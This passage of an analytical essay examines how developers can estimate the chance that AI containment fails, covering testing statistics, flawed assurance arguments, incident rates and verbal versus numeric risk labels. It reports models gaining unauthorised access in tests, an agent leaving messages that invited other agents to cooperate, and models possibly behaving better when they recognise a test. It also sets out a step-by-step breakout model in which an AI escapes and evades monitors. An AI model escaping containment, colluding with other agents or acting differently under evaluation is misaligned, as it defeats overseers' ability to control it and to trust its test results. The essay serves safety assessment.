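Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no assurance could be good enough. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If the safety arguments for a sandbox and a separate monitoring system each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. It is difficult to keep the flaws unrelated when the same company builds both systems.

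The weakest part of the method is the estimate of how likely a breach is if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what the equivalent figure should be for particle accelerators. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies a similar problem, in which an expert doubts their own estimate. The most cautious answer is to assume that the system is certain to fail if the argument is wrong. The table shows how much this choice matters when the original estimate is one in a million.

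| Chance of a flaw | Breach 1% likely if flawed | Breach 10% likely if flawed | Breach certain if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

The answers range from 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 10, so a developer who uses this correction should publish both inputs and the reasons for them.

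### What a clean test record can show

Testing provides evidence that does not depend on an argument about the design. If each of n independent tests has a probability p of a breach, the chance of no breaches is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. A higher p would make a clean record even less likely, so after n tests without a breach, we can say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

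300 clean tests therefore support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1% per test, and supporting a claim of at most one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests. At an hour each, these would take more than 340 years of computer time, though a company could run many at once. For the five models with no incidents in AISI's exercise, 44 clean runs rule out only rates above about 7%.

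*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed how serious this limit is for critical software. Regulators wanted aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement was reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But it was difficult to prove that a system met the requirement.

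If an observer with no prior opinion about a program's reliability watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more. To get even odds of a billion more, the observer would have to watch for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. An observer can reach those odds sooner only by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable, and that belief needs evidence of its own.

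Littlewood and Strigini found that the other usual sources of evidence add less than engineers hope:

- **A good track record.** If a team's previous n systems all succeeded, and we had no earlier opinion of its methods, the chance of success for the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successful sandboxes, that gives 90%.
- **Separate versions.** Programs written by different teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a backup is less independent than it looks.
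- **Repairs.** A fix can introduce a new fault, so the repaired program needs a long clean record of its own.

They did not deny that very reliable software exists. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But they argued that nobody could have shown this reliability in advance. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate such high reliability by testing.

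AI makes some of these problems worse. Test results carry over to real use only if the test resembles real use, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. A developer that replaces its model every few months also has to start gathering evidence again with each new model.

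Asking a model to escape is a more demanding test than watching it do ordinary work. An engineer can load a bridge well beyond its normal traffic and infer how it will hold up on ordinary days. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no comparable scale of stress. A hundred failed escape attempts are surely stronger evidence of containment than a hundred ordinary runs, but nobody knows how many ordinary runs would provide the same evidence.

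### Adding up over many runs

Anthropic's first search found unauthorised access to real systems in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ per run. If every run had that probability, p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such incident in n runs would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches 50% at about 16,300 runs and 90% at about 54,000. A probability that looks negligible for one run can therefore make an incident likely in a single large testing programme.

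The estimate depends on what counts as one event, however, because the six runs were not independent. All six shared the open connection in Irregular's test environment, and four hit the same company. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's incidents as a supply-chain problem, not as independent failures of the models.

| What counts as one event | Number | Rate per run | Even odds of an event by |
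|---|---|---|---|
| A run with unauthorised access | 6 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 16,300 runs |
| An incident involving one organisation | 3 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 32,600 runs |
| The shared cause, an open connection | 1 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 97,700 runs |

None of these rates is likely to describe the next test. Suppose that only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had an open connection. The rate among those runs would be 0.6%, with even odds of an incident after about 115 runs, and the rate among the others would be zero. The average across all runs would greatly understate the risk in an environment with an open connection and overstate it in a sealed one.

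A shared flaw also changes how risk adds up across runs. Suppose a sandbox has a 1% chance of containing a flaw and, if it does, each run has a 10% chance of a breach. The chance of a breach in any one run is then 1 in 1,000. If 100 runs were independent, the chance of at least one breach would be about 9.5%. Because all the runs use the same sandbox, it is about 1%, roughly the chance that the sandbox has a flaw. If it has one, the developer should expect about ten breaches. The average number of breaches is the same whether or not the runs are independent, so a developer that reports only the chance of at least one breach leaves out how bad a failure would be.

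One run can also make the next more dangerous. In AISI's test, an agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents, along with instructions for using accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them.

The choice of denominator also matters. Anthropic's wider search included the fourth incident, along with many transcripts that had nothing to do with hacking. If that incident was a single run, the rate becomes 7 in 481 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the earlier rate, even though the models had not become any safer. A developer should therefore report incidents separately for each environment and kind of test, grouped by cause.

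### Are past security failures a fair comparison?

One way to estimate the chance that a new sandbox will fail is to start from how often systems declared secure have failed in the past. This works only if those systems are similar enough to the new sandbox.

There are good reasons to expect AI containment to do better than smartcards and voting machines. A thief can attack a stolen card in private for months, but a sandboxed model runs on its developers' computers, where they can record its actions and stop it. Developers can put several barriers around the model, so that no single flaw is enough to let it out. They can repair a sandbox within hours, while nobody can update the YubiKeys already sold with Infineon's faulty library. They also have some control over the attacker, since they train the model and decide when it runs. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*,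 a talk on Anthropic's first sabotage report, Bowman (2025) was fairly convinced that current models had no hidden malign intentions waiting to emerge.

There are also reasons to expect AI containment to do worse. A model starts inside the system, often with permission to run code, while most attackers have to break in first. Roche needed two years of intermittent work to break the Infineon chip, but a developer may run thousands of copies of a capable model at once. Several developers may rely on the same testing company or hypervisor, so one flaw can affect them all. And a new model may be much better at hacking than the model the sandbox was designed for.

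AI models that are better at hacking also help defenders. According to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Sandboxes will be safer if their operators install the fixes. But a model that can find flaws for a defender can also find the ones that remain in its own sandbox.

The flawed-argument formula helps to settle this dispute because the two sides are mostly discussing different terms in it. The security record is a reasonable guide to the chance that an assurance contains a hidden flaw, because people with limited time and an interest in approval assess sandboxes, just as they assessed chips and voting machines. Even so, famous failures don't show how often assurances contain such flaws. The record is a poor guide to the chance that a flaw leads to a breach, because that depends on the model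 and on how well anyone is watching it.

Barriers, monitoring and control over the model should lower the estimated chance that containment fails only if the developer has them running and has tested them. OpenAI and Anthropic left their strongest monitoring out of the tests that went wrong in 2026. Bowman acknowledged in 2025 that no leading developer yet had all the infrastructure needed to show convincingly that it could catch a misbehaving model in time. The reasons for a higher estimate apply whatever the developer does, because a model that can run code starts inside the boundary.

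### Building an estimate from expert judgment

Since neither testing nor history gives a reliable rate, some researchers build estimates from smaller parts. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as setting out the steps by which a hazard could lead to harm, then estimating how likely each step is and how bad the result would be. They argue that AI companies mostly measure what their models can do, which is only one input to such an estimate.

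A very simple model of a breakout might look like this:

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| The model tries to get out | 10% |
| The sandbox has a flaw it could use | 20% |
| The model finds the flaw | 30% |
| The monitors fail to stop it in time | 10% |
| **All four** | **0.06%** |

These numbers are invented, but the layout lets readers see where they disagree and how quickly the answer can change. A more capable model might be twice as likely to find the flaw and twice as likely to get past the monitors, which would make a breakout four times as likely. Touzet and colleagues criticise published estimates for overlooking such dependencies between steps.

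The inputs often have to come from experts. Touzet and colleagues recommend a structured procedure that includes calibration, so that the organisers know how far to trust each expert. SaferAI, where most of them work, has tried the general approach on cyber attacks. Its researchers built nine models of attacks by people using AI and asked nine security experts to estimate how much AI would help at various steps. The experts answered twice, with a discussion in between. The researchers did not model an AI breaking out on its own.

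Critics doubt that combining many narrow estimates produces a good overall one. Experts may agree about every step and still disagree about the total because the model leaves out something important, such as defenders improving their systems after the first attacks. In that case, it would be better to ask for the overall figure directly. But experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and two people who give different totals may have imagined different scenarios. Asking for both the narrow estimates and the overall figure would show whether the two are consistent. A gap between them is a warning that the model leaves something out.

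The first large study of reactor risk in the United States, published in 1975, gave a useful list of the ways a reactor could fail, even though its probabilities were disputed. The study drew heavy criticism, and in 1979 the regulator withdrew its support for some of the findings. Two months later, small failures combined into a serious accident at Three Mile Island, which was roughly the kind of accident the study had drawn attention to.

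Touzet and colleagues also found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. AI developers cannot yet offer comparable guarantees, because nobody can work out from a model's design what it will do.

### Words or numbers?

Anthropic mostly states its risk judgments in words. The main claims in its August 2026 report use phrases such as "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated". Bowman explained that the company calls such documents risk reports and not safety cases because, in other industries, a safety case often implies rigorous methods backed by decades of failure statistics, which AI does not have.

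A fair argument for stating the probability in words is that a figure like 0.06% looks more precise than its inputs justify, and people tend to quote a number without its conditions. A careful "unlikely" can be more honest than a number that someone invented because one was required.

But verbal labels are so vague that even careful readers can disagree about what they mean. In 2025 Anthropic called the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 "very low". METR agreed that it was "low", and Bowman then described METR as agreeing that the risk was very low. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. Because the label stayed the same, readers could not tell how much the risk had risen.

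In August Anthropic raised its risk label for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's own arguments still pointed to "very low", but it chose the higher label because it had become less certain of them. This corrects for the chance that an argument is flawed, using a verbal label instead of a number. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed with the change but doubted Anthropic's claim that it had covered the important ways a model could cause a catastrophe. The company's list contains eight dangers it has already prepared for, which is little evidence about dangers not on the list.

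Probabilities stated in words are also hard to combine. If three things must all go wrong and each is "unlikely", a reader who takes that to mean 20% gets a combined probability of 0.8%, while one who takes it to mean 5% gets 0.0125%, which is 64 times lower.

A developer can keep using terms such as "very low" and publish the range of probabilities that each one covers. The British government's National Risk Register similarly sorts threats into bands of likelihood and impact. For frequent events, such as a model trying a forbidden connection, developers have enough data to give a figure and let others score its accuracy. For a catastrophe, a wide range is more honest than a single figure. Readers should not assume that "very low" means 1 in 100,000 if the developer will not say whether it could mean 1 in 100.
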